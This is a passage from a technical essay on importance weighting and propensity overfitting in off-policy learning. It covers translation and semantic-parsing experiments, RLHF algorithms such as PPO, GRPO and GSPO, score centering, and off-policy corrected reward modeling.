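Lawrence and colleagues call this *deterministic propensity matching*. It can't correct for the old system's choices, and when all the rewards are positive, its estimate, like that of IPS, is highest if the new system copies the whole log. The mean weight doesn't help detect such copying. No weight can exceed 1, so the mean reaches 1 only when the new system copies every logged translation.

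The reweighted form divides by the sum of the weights, as SNIPS does:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

As with SNIPS, the learner can still gain by keeping only the translations with the best rewards. The third objective adds a reward model r̂, much like the doubly robust estimator:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ωᵢ (rᵢ − c r̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) + c Σₐ r̂(xᵢ,a) π(a|xᵢ) ]

Here ωᵢ is π(aᵢ|xᵢ) divided by its average over the log, and c controls how much the estimate relies on the model. Lawrence and colleagues tried c = 1 and the value that minimises the variance, c = Cov(r, r̂) / Var(r̂).

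Suppose a log contains one translation for each of two sentences. The first translation has a reward of 0.6, and an alternative would get 0.8. The second has a reward of 0.3, and its alternative would get 0.1. A crude reward model predicts the logged rewards correctly and predicts 0.7 and 0.2 for the alternatives.

| Policy | Deterministic | Reweighted | With reward model (c = 1) | True average reward |
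|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Replaces only the first | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Replaces only the second | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The reweighted form ranks the policies in reverse order of quality. It compares rewards across sentences, so a policy scores well by moving probability away from the logged translation of the hard sentence, even though that translation is the best one. A longer log wouldn't help, because the old system would give the same two translations every time.

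### The translation experiments

The main task was to adapt a German-to-English system to TED talks. Lawrence and colleagues trained the system on text from other sources, such as parliamentary debates, and had it translate 122,000 sentences from the talks. The reward for each translation was its sentence-level BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second task, they adapted a French-to-English system to news, using 30,000 sentences. For comparison, they created logs by sampling translations at random and trained on those with ordinary importance weights. The table gives the starting system's BLEU score on test sentences, the gain from each method, and the score of a system tuned on in-domain references.

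| Task | Logged translation | Start | Reweighted | Reward model, c = 1 | Reward model, chosen c | In-domain references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | Most probable | 22.76 | +0.67 | +1.41 | +2.02 | 25.58 |
| TED | Sampled | 22.76 | +0.58 | +2.04 | +2.09 | 25.58 |
| News | Most probable | 25.27 | +0.94 | +1.05 | +1.13 | 28.08 |
| News | Sampled | 25.27 | +0.81 | +1.18 | +0.95 | 28.08 |

On logs of the most probable translations, the best method closed 72 per cent of the gap to the reference-tuned system on TED and 40 per cent on news. The reward model helped even though its estimates for individual sentences differed from the true scores by an average of 15 BLEU points on TED and 11 on news.

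Sampling made little difference. The only significant gap between logs with and without sampling was on TED with c = 1, and Lawrence and colleagues conclude that logging without randomness is acceptable. They suggest that the variety of source sentences provides *implicit exploration* (a different idea from the estimator of that name). For example, the German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution. If the old system translates it as "bench" in some sentences and "bank" in others, the learner can use the rewards to learn which contexts suit each word, even though each sentence has only one logged translation.

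This explanation is plausible for the systems they used, which scored translations with a linear model of 12 features on TED and 14 on news. With so few parameters, the learner can't easily stop fitting one hard sentence while still fitting the rest, as a large network could.

The simulated feedback also made the task easier because it had no human noise and measured almost the same quantity as the final test. Lawrence and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and stopping point by BLEU on separate validation sentences, so the procedure still needed some reference translations.

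Without reference translations, it would have been hard to tell from the log whether a system had improved. In a separate test, Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 sampled translations to estimate the BLEU score of the reference-tuned system. The reweighted estimate was 4.0 points too high on TED and 7.8 points too low on news. The estimates that used a reward model were 1 to 8 points too high. Most of these errors are larger than the 2.8-point gap between the starting system and the reference-tuned one.

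### Human judgements of a semantic parser

A semantic parser turns a question into a query that a database can run. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, used real human feedback to train one for OpenStreetMap, a geographical database. Few people can read OpenStreetMap's query language, and the answers are often impractical to check, such as a count of 951 hotels in Paris.

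Their interface converts each query into a short list of statements, such as the town, the type of place and the distance, and the user marks each one right or wrong. For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the parser's query gave the direction as "South", so a user could reject that statement and accept others. A script then assigns each judgement to the corresponding tokens, the small units that make up the query. Nine users judged 995 queries, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per query, and marked 531 of them entirely correct.

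The parser was a neural network, so reweighting over the whole log at every step would have been too slow. Lawrence and Riezler instead used *one-step-late* reweighting, which divides each mini-batch's weighted rewards by the mean weight of the whole log, calculated with earlier parameters. They updated this mean about four times per pass through the log.

Their gradient formula doesn't support their argument that this keeps the desirable properties of reweighting. The SNIPS gradient subtracts the current estimate from every reward, which removes the incentive to copy. In the one-step-late version, the denominator is constant between updates, so the subtraction disappears and only the size of each step changes. When they calculated the denominator only once, the result was almost the same as with no reweighting (63.82 against 63.85 in the simulated experiment described below).

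The missing subtraction did little harm here because each query received a reward of 1 if every statement was right and 0 otherwise. A learner that copies everything with a positive reward therefore copies only queries that users approved. The harm would be greater with graded ratings, where a poor output can still receive a positive reward.

They also tried rewarding each token separately:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ log π(aᵢⱼ | xᵢ, earlier tokens)

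This is ordinary supervised learning restricted to the tokens that users approved. In a later workshop paper, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) explain that training ignores rejected tokens instead of discouraging them. The formula contains no importance weights.

The next table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that are correct. For the last column, a program compared 22,765 queries with the correct ones.

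| Training method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised learning on fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Deterministic objective | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Deterministic, one-step-late | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token rewards, one-step-late | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method gained 0.99 points, a small but statistically significant improvement over both the starting parser and supervised learning on the correct queries. With simulated feedback, the gain was 6.96 points. (The paper's text gives 7.45, but its table and Lawrence and Riezler's conference slides give 6.96.) The simulated log was 23 times as large and free of human error, so the comparison doesn't show how much additional human feedback would have helped.

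Most of the corrected mistakes were wrong database tags. For a question about the closest florist, the starting parser searched for retail land, while the trained one searched for florists. No user had supplied the right tag, so the parser had probably used it correctly in another logged query, which would be a case of implicit exploration.

### Star ratings from eBay customers

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used a log of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Customers had given the translations about 148,000 ratings of one to five stars.

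The customers' ratings were very unreliable. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their average scores correlated at −0.05 with the customers' ratings. The annotators also agreed little with each other. Customers gave one translation of a title for bean seeds 1 star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. Customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase instead of the translation.

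| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Deterministic objective, real ratings | 28.19 |
| Deterministic objective, shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| Reward model, real ratings | 28.41 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Imitating only five-star translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random sample of the same size | 34.16 |

The deterministic objective did equally well when the ratings were assigned to translations at random, so the learner had gained nothing from the ratings. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced them with simulated ratings based on references, the same objective reached 30.19, and the version with a reward model reached 31.11. This suggests the ratings were the main problem, although the simulated log also contained translations from a different system.

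Imitating the log without using the ratings raised BLEU by 6 points. The starting system had never seen product titles, while the logged translations came from eBay's own production system. Copying a log can therefore help a lot when the logging policy is better than the learner's starting point, but that improvement is not evidence that the learner can use feedback.

Kreutzer and colleagues also repeated the earlier French-to-English news experiment with a neural network. The reweighted deterministic objective, which had added 0.94 BLEU to the linear system, left the network's score unchanged at about 27.5. Adding a reward model raised it to 28.2. The network may have been too flexible for implicit exploration to work well, but the reweighting also differed, covering one mini-batch at a time (30 titles in the eBay experiments), while the linear systems had used batches of at least 10,000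 sentences.

These experiments therefore can't establish how importance weights behave in current language models, which are far larger and usually sample their responses at random. Sampling provides some of the support that deterministic logging lacks, but it also makes the propensity of a long response tiny, which can produce extreme weights. Most of these experiments couldn't test the effect of such weights, because every propensity was 1 and so no weight could exceed 1.

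### More reliable feedback

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with eBay's search logs. They took cases where a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, and rewarded the words in a translation that matched the search. This rule can score any translation, even one that isn't in the log, so the learner could sample several candidates and compare them. The share of search terms that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46 per cent for the starting system to 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for imitation alone. BLEU was 34.52, barely above the score for imitation.

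Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more careful ratings would help. They asked university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better of two. Agreement was about the same for both tasks, at 0.23 and 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting for each student's habit of rating high or low, and keeping only the eight most consistent students, raised agreement on the five-point scale to 0.51. Keeping the five most consistent students in the other group raised agreement on the paired comparisons to only 0.39.

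A reward model trained on the five-point ratings improved the translation system by more than 1 BLEU point. Learning directly from the logged ratings gave a smaller but still significant improvement. Careful ratings of 800 translations therefore helped more than the customers' 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles.

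## What goes wrong when a language model learns from an older model's responses?

Developers seldom train current language models on one fixed log, because a model can keep writing new responses to learn from. But the responses often come from a slightly older version of the model, and tiny differences between versions can compound into extreme importance weights over a long response.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

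In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their preferences. The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score usually includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the initial model (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For mathematics, a program that checks the final answer often replaces the reward model.

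Lambert notes that many implementations treat the entire response as a single action. RLHF is then a contextual bandit:

| Bandit | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Context x | Prompt |
| Action a | Complete response |
| Logging policy π₀ | The version of the model that wrote the response |
| Target policy π | The version in training |
| Propensity p | The product of the probabilities that π₀ gave to the response's tokens |
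| Reward r | The score from the reward model or checking program |

This is easier than learning from an advertising log in two ways. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so support is complete unless the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens. Developers can also test a new model at any time by scoring responses it generates, without experimenting on live users.

### Three sources of mismatch

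Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so developers often make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model being trained differs from the one that generated the responses. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on an eight-billion-parameter model. After 1,600 updates in total, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4 for all three algorithms tested.

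Many systems also generate responses and train at the same time. Several workers generate responses with the last version of the model they received, while another program keeps updating the model. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a batch for update 8 that contains responses from versions 5 and 7. Long responses take longer to generate, so they tend to be the most out of date when they reach the training program.

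The third source is the software, because developers generate responses with one program and train with another, each designed to be fast at its own task. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two programs can give the same token very different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical, which makes the responses off-policy before training has changed the model. For some tokens, the generating program gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0.

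Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of old parameters from the effect of different software. They use the training program to calculate a third probability, from the old parameters:

log (new, training / old, generating) = log (new, training / old, training) + log (old, training / old, generating)

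The first term on the right is the policy lag, and the second is the numerical discrepancy. When the generating program stored the parameters in a compressed 8-bit format, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. When a generator kept its old parameters, the policy lag grew about a hundredfold over 40 updates.

Li and colleagues also list recording errors like those in advertising logs. If the program generating the responses excludes unlikely tokens but reports the probabilities it calculated before excluding them, the logged propensities are wrong.

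### How token ratios multiply

A model writes a response one token at a time, so the importance weight of the whole response is a product:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(aₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Li and Liu (2025) show that weighting each response by this product gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The trouble is its variance. Suppose that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normal, with a standard deviation s of 0.05. A typical token's probability has then changed by only about 5 per cent. Each logarithm must have a mean of −s²/2, because the expected ratio is 1. Over T tokens, log w has a mean of −Ts²/2 and a variance of Ts², so

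E[w²] = exp(−Ts² + 2Ts²) = exp(Ts²)

The effective sample size is n / E[w²], which is a share exp(−Ts²) of the batch.

| Tokens | Variance of log w | Effective share of the batch | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 0.0004% | 0.002 |

When responses are 1,000 tokens long, a batch of 512 is worth about 42 equally weighted responses. At 5,000 tokens, about one response in 5,000 has a weight above 500, and these rare responses account for half of the expected weight. Most batches of 512 contain none of them, so the batch's mean weight is usually far below 1. As with Criteo's large banners, the mean can be this low without any overfitting.

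Real token ratios do not fit a normal distribution well. In one set of runs, Li and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the tokens accounted for 78 per cent of the total lag after five updates. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they found that the effective sample size, calculated token by token, fell below half at update 11, three updates earlier than a normal distribution would have predicted.

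Most algorithms weight each token only by its own ratio, which is the new model's probability of choosing that token divided by the older model's. This corrects for how often the new model would choose the token, but not for how often it would have written the text before it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) show in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that an exact correction needs the product of all the ratios up to that point. They found that training with the simpler weights was unstable when the responses came from a much older model.

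### What PPO's clip does to the incentive

Much of the early work on RLHF used *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which limits how much the learner can gain from changing a probability. Let A be the *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline. PPO maximises the average of

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The ratio w usually belongs to a single token, and a common value of ε is 0.2.

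If A is positive, the smaller of the two products is A × min(w, 1 + ε). If A is negative, multiplying by it reverses the order, so the smaller product is A × max(w, 1 − ε). With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good token is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old model, or a bad token is less than 0.8 times as likely.

This greatly reduces how much a policy gains from either form of propensity overfitting. In the earlier log of ten records, where every reward was 1 (a loss of −1), the memorising policy would have an IPS value of 100, but its value under PPO's objective, without a baseline, would be 1.2. If every reward were −1 instead, a policy that avoided all ten actions would have an IPS value of 0, the best possible, but PPO's objective would rise only from −1 to −0.8.

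When the advantage A is positive, PPO's formula caps the weight w as CRM does, with 1 + ε in place of M. But Swaminathan and Joachims used a cap of 100, so their learner could gain far more from over-representation. CRM needs no lower limit, because its shifted losses give the learner no reason to avoid logged actions. Unlike CRM, which caps every weight, PPO sets no upper limit on w when A is negative. A bad token whose probability has risen sharply can therefore produce a very large gradient, as He and colleagues point out. Some implementations add another cap for this case.

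The clip removes any gain from moving a ratio further outside the range, but it does not pull the ratio back in. All tokens share the model's parameters, so updates for other tokens can still move the ratio further away.

PPO also has to measure the ratio relative to the model that wrote the responses. In one test by Li and colleagues, that model was up to 40 updates old, but the PPO runs measured each ratio relative to the model at the start of the current batch. The clipped ratios therefore left out nearly all of the change since the responses were written. Accuracy on arithmetic puzzles fell from 8.2 per cent to 0. Another method, which clipped ratios relative to the model that wrote the responses and made other corrections, reached 31.7 per cent.

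Old responses cause problems even with the right reference, because more ratios fall outside the range. *BAPO* (2025) found that older responses led to more clipped tokens, a faster loss of variety in the model's output, and less stable training. These tests used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which combines PPO's clip with a baseline for each prompt. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) widened the range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5, which restored fast early learning. However, it traced later collapses to tokens with a negative advantage and an already low ratio. PPO's usual lower limit would have excluded these tokens.

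### One ratio for the whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes GSPO, which applies a single ratio to every token in a response because the reward also belongs to the whole response. The ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = w^(1/T)

GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Without the exponent in its importance ratio, a few tokens could change the ratio greatly, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

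The exponent removes almost all of the reweighting. In the example with 1,000 tokens, about 1 per cent of responses have a weight above 11.3, but 11.3 to the power of 1/1,000 is only 1.002. Another 1 per cent have a weight below 0.007, which becomes 0.995. The ratio still shows which responses' probabilities have changed most, so it is useful for clipping, but it barely corrects for how often the new model would write each response.

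An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) fits this calculation. Removing GSPO's weights but keeping its clip left training rewards on mathematics problems mostly the same. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence that the clip is the important component. However, *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that removing the weights eliminates the variance caused by large ratios but introduces a bias that grows with the gap between the two models.

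### Learning from bad responses

The choice between weighted and unweighted learning matters most for bad responses. Suppose a response had a probability of 0.1 when the old model wrote it, and received a reward of −1. A language model turns scores into probabilities with exponentials. If this response had a single score, raising that score would increase log π at a rate of 1 − π. Training would therefore change the score in proportion to −w(1 − π) with an importance weight w, and −(1 − π) without one.

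| Current probability π | Weighted push | Unweighted push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.099 | −0.99 |
| 0.0001 | −0.001 | −1.00 |

The weighted push fades as the response becomes less likely, but the unweighted push does not, because the learner is maximising −log π, which has no upper limit. Le Roux and colleagues explain that this eventually damages the model. The danger is much smaller with fresh responses, since a response with a probability of 0.0001 will rarely appear in the next batch, whereas in an old batch it remains for every update.

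Fading is a disadvantage for good responses, because if one has become a thousand times less likely, its weighted update is also a thousand times weaker, and the model is slow to relearn it. Le Roux and colleagues' method, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR), therefore multiplies r∇log π by 1 if the reward is positive or zero, and by min(w, 1) if it is negative.

For a good response, this is equivalent to replacing w in the objective with 1 + log w, which is never greater than w. The memorising policy in the example with ten logged records would have a value of 5.6 instead of 100. TOPR reduces the gain from over-representation but doesn't remove it. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that successful methods without importance weights work because they target more cautious policies than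 their formulas suggest.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on the language model Llama 3 8B. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and then trained on them once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training without importance weights helped at first, but by the end most of the model's solutions were invalid. PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside its clipping range. The model kept improving with TOPR, which did substantially better than training on the right answers alone.

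Ordinary importance weights did as well as TOPR in this setting. Le Roux and colleagues then used a dataset with 60 per cent wrong answers and raised the limit on the size of each gradient from 1 to 100. Training with ordinary weights now raised the model's share of bad solutions from 12 to 31 per cent, while TOPR still improved on the original model. The cap on the weights therefore seems to matter mainly when other safeguards are weak.

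### A baseline for each prompt

BanditNet uses one baseline, λ, for the whole log, but RLHF algorithms often use a separate baseline for each prompt, which they can estimate by sampling several responses to that prompt. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline for a response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and two responses to a hard prompt have rewards of 0.3 and 0.1. With a single baseline of 0.5, the learner would repeat both responses to the easy prompt and avoid both responses to the hard one. With leave-one-out baselines, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.2 for each prompt, so the learner favours the better response to each. Sampling several responses to the same prompt therefore makes it much easier to find the context-specific baselines that Brandfonbrener and colleagues considered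 hard to learn.

The advantages for each prompt add up to zero. If all the responses to a prompt have the same weight, the weighted sum is also zero, whatever that weight is. So at the start of a batch, the learner can't gain by making all the sampled responses more likely. Once the model has improved, it can. If the weights for the easy prompt are 1.2 and 0.8, the average of wA is 0.04, and doubling both weights would double it. PPO's clip then limits the gain.

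A baseline also sets the balance between good and bad examples. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of c gives each right answer an influence of 1 − c and each wrong answer an influence of 1 + c. If a share q of the responses is right, their share of the total influence is

q(1 − c) / [ q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 + c) ]

If the baseline equals the average reward, 2q − 1, this share is always 50 per cent. Le Roux and colleagues got the best results with a share of 10 to 20 per cent. In a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the average reward is 0, but a share in that range requires a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8.

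BanditNet did best with the opposite balance, probably because a right guess in the image experiment revealed the correct label. When a language model trains on its own solutions, the correct ones mostly keep it close to what it already does.

### A bias that per-prompt baselines leave behind

A per-prompt baseline cancels constant rewards across whole responses, but not at each token. Suppose a response has begun well and either of two next tokens would lead to an advantage of 1. The old model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Since the tokens are equally good, an update should not favour either.

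Unweighted learning does favour one of them. For the token with the current probability of 0.6, the average push on its score is

0.8 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.2

This moves the model back towards the old one. If both tokens led to an advantage of −1, the push would be −0.2, away from the old model. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this effect drift. Drift depends on the rewards only through their average at that point in the response, so it carries no information about which token is better. *Score centering* calculates the average push that would occur if all tokens were equally good, and subtracts it. Exact importance weights would also cancel the drift.

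In both drift and propensity overfitting, the learner copies or avoids recorded choices regardless of which were better. Drift occurs because the importance weights are missing, and it remains even with unlimited data. Propensity overfitting can occur even when the weights are correct, because the learner fits a single finite log.

### Tests on software mismatch and old responses

Yao and colleagues corrected for software differences with *truncated importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio or by a fixed cap, whichever is smaller. The method improved training of a 32-billion-parameter model. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it also stabilises training when the generating program stores the parameters at much lower precision.

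Li and colleagues compared this correction with score centering, using a cap of 2. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The generator used the compressed 8-bit format in one condition and kept its original parameters for all 40 updates in the other. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers, averaged over three runs.

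| Correction | Compressed generator | Old generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Training on matching responses | 46.5 | 46.5 |

The test had only 64 problems, with eight attempts at each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Either correction alone almost solved the problem when the generator was compressed, but even both together fell well short when the generator was old. Li and colleagues explain that the numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant, while the lag grows because an error in one update moves the model further from the generator, which increases the error in the next.

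Truncated weights stopped working on the 1.7-billion-parameter model as soon as the effective sample size fell below half. Whenever this happens, Li and colleagues' method copies the current parameters to the generator, which prevented collapses that their other corrections did not. This is like collecting a new advertising log instead of continuing to reweight the old one.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) also suggests that the failures are systematic. Runs with different random seeds all collapsed in the same batch, after nearly identical training curves. If a few unlucky responses with huge weights had caused the collapses, the timing should have varied more.

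Mathematics problems may be an easy case. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) found that score centering worked on them but failed in Crafter, a game in which each action changes what the player can do next. It also failed when the model generating the responses was updated too rarely. In these tests, the damage could be invisible in the rewards of the old model's responses and appear only when the new model was tested on its own.

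### Is this propensity overfitting?

Nobody seems to have published measurements of propensity overfitting under that name in RLHF. The closest evidence is *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for the training program Swift, which lists the average importance weight among the figures the program can record and gives its ideal value as 1.0. Developers can therefore monitor this average, but, as with advertising logs, a value far from 1 can have causes other than overfitting.

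GMC-GRPO, a method from He and colleagues, goes further and limits the mean weight during training. It averages the weights of all the responses to a prompt. If the average exceeds 1 + ε, it scales all the weights down until the average equals that limit. For example, if four responses have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 5.6, the average is 2, and with a limit of 1.2 the method multiplies each weight by 0.6. An older method, TIC-GRPO, would drop the response with a weight of 5.6 and leave the others unchanged.

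Above the limit, this method is almost the same as SNIPS, because it divides every weight by the mean weight of the group. Below the limit, it does nothing, so it can't correct a mean weight that is too low. He and colleagues designed it to control the gradient's size with as little bias as possible, and they don't present it as a remedy for propensity overfitting.

They tested it on three models, with responses about 140 to 160 updates old on average. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. VCPO, from *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low and uses a baseline chosen to minimise variance.

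| Parameters | GRPO | VCPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 21.6 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| 4 billion | 28.0 | 33.6 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| 8 billion | 36.1 | 43.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

These figures are for randomly sampled answers. When each model always chose the most probable next token, GMC-GRPO and TIC-GRPO were within 1.4 points of each other, and TIC-GRPO was ahead on the model with four billion parameters. In a separate test without delays, GRPO, TIC-GRPO and GMC-GRPO reached similar accuracy, so the large gap between GRPO and the other two appears to come from old responses. Limiting the mean weight can help, but it also makes noisy updates smaller, which could explain the gain even if there was no propensity overfitting.

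The link between propensity overfitting and these failures is therefore an inference. A language model is flexible enough to raise the probability of almost every response in a batch, and with old data it has more updates to do so. Sampling new responses often, PPO's clip and per-prompt baselines all reduce the effect.

Developers could apply the earlier check with held-out records by having the old model write two sets of responses to the same prompts and training the new model on only one. The weights of whole responses would vary too much to compare usefully, but the average token ratio on the unused set has an expected value of 1, however long the responses are. If the average on the training set were clearly different, the new model would have fitted the particular responses it trained on.

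## Can importance weights correct learning from old preference data?

A language model can be trained on newly sampled responses while its reward still depends on old human judgements, because people usually compare responses from an early version of the model. As the language model changes, the reward model has to score kinds of response that nobody compared. Its scores often keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, a problem called *reward over-optimisation*.

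Researchers have used importance weights to reweight the comparisons that train the reward model, to reweight comparisons that train the language model directly, and to penalise a model when its responses differ too much from those that people judged.

### An error in the reward or an error in the estimate

Reward over-optimisation and propensity overfitting can both make a poor model look good. Propensity overfitting makes the weighted average wrong even if every logged reward is accurate, as in the example with ten records. In reward over-optimisation, the reward itself is wrong, so even its exact average is misleading.

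Suppose a weighted estimate from old responses puts a new model's average reward at 0.9. The developer has the new model write fresh responses and scores them with the same reward model. If they average 0.6, the weighted estimate was wrong. If they average 0.9 but people would give them 0.6, the reward model is wrong. RLHF already samples and scores fresh responses, so the first error is much easier to detect than the second, which requires new human judgements.

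### Why a reward model goes out of date

Reward models usually rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A difference of 1 means people prefer the better response about 73 per cent of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r̂(x,a₊) − r̂(x,a₋)), where r̂ is the reward model, a₊ is the preferred response and a₋ is the rejected one.

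*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this estimate is inconsistent once the language model has changed. As the number of comparisons grows, the reward model converges to the best available fit on the early model's responses. That fit generally differs from the best fit on the current model's responses, and collecting more comparisons of the early model's responses doesn't remove the difference.

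For example, suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 50 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and score. The early language model mostly writes summaries of 20 to 50 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better. The language model then learns to write 100-word summaries, which score higher but which people like less.

The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. A reward model that could represent both the rise and the fall could learn them from the same comparisons without weights, provided the early model sometimes wrote long summaries. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models are too simple in this way, and that assumption seems safe.

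### Reweighting the comparisons

Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), gives each comparison the weight

w = [π(a₊|x) / π₀(a₊|x)] × [π(a₋|x) / π₀(a₋|x)]

where π₀ is the early model that wrote both responses and π is the current one. If the current model is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The probability that a person prefers a₊ doesn't appear, because it depends only on the two responses and cancels. The method therefore needs no new labels or responses. In the summary example, the few comparisons between long summaries would gain weight until the slope reversed.

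This use of weights doesn't cause propensity overfitting, because the learner can't change the weights to lower its loss. The language model stays fixed while the reward model trains. Variance is still a problem. The error bound for OCRM is proportional to the largest weight, and each weight is a product over all the tokens of two responses.

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every update to the language model, but OCRM retrains it after every 100,000 sampled responses. The KL penalty normally keeps the language model close to π₀. OCRM also moves the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the language model, because the new reward model should be most accurate there.

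Ackermann and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. They replace the denominator with a mixture of 90 per cent of the old probability and 10 per cent of the new one, so no weight can exceed 10. Then they raise the result to the power 0.001, which removes nearly all of the correction. The largest possible weight becomes 1.0023, a weight of one in a million becomes about 0.99, and even a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ becomes 0.91.

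They suggest that the exponent is roughly equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the token ratios, as GSPO does. But for two responses of 106 tokens each, the length in their chatbot experiments, a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, five times the one they use.

### Results on summaries and chatbot replies

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot replies. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges, both for labelling about 278,000 comparisons and for scoring the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model scored the trained model's response higher than a reference response.

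| Task | Model | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

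OCRM beat standard RLHF in every row, by a lot on summaries and a little on chatbot replies. Only the first row is an average of several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent after three rounds. The extra reward model training added about a fifth to the running time.

I'd expect weights this close to 1 to do little, and a further test suggests that most of the gain came from elsewhere.

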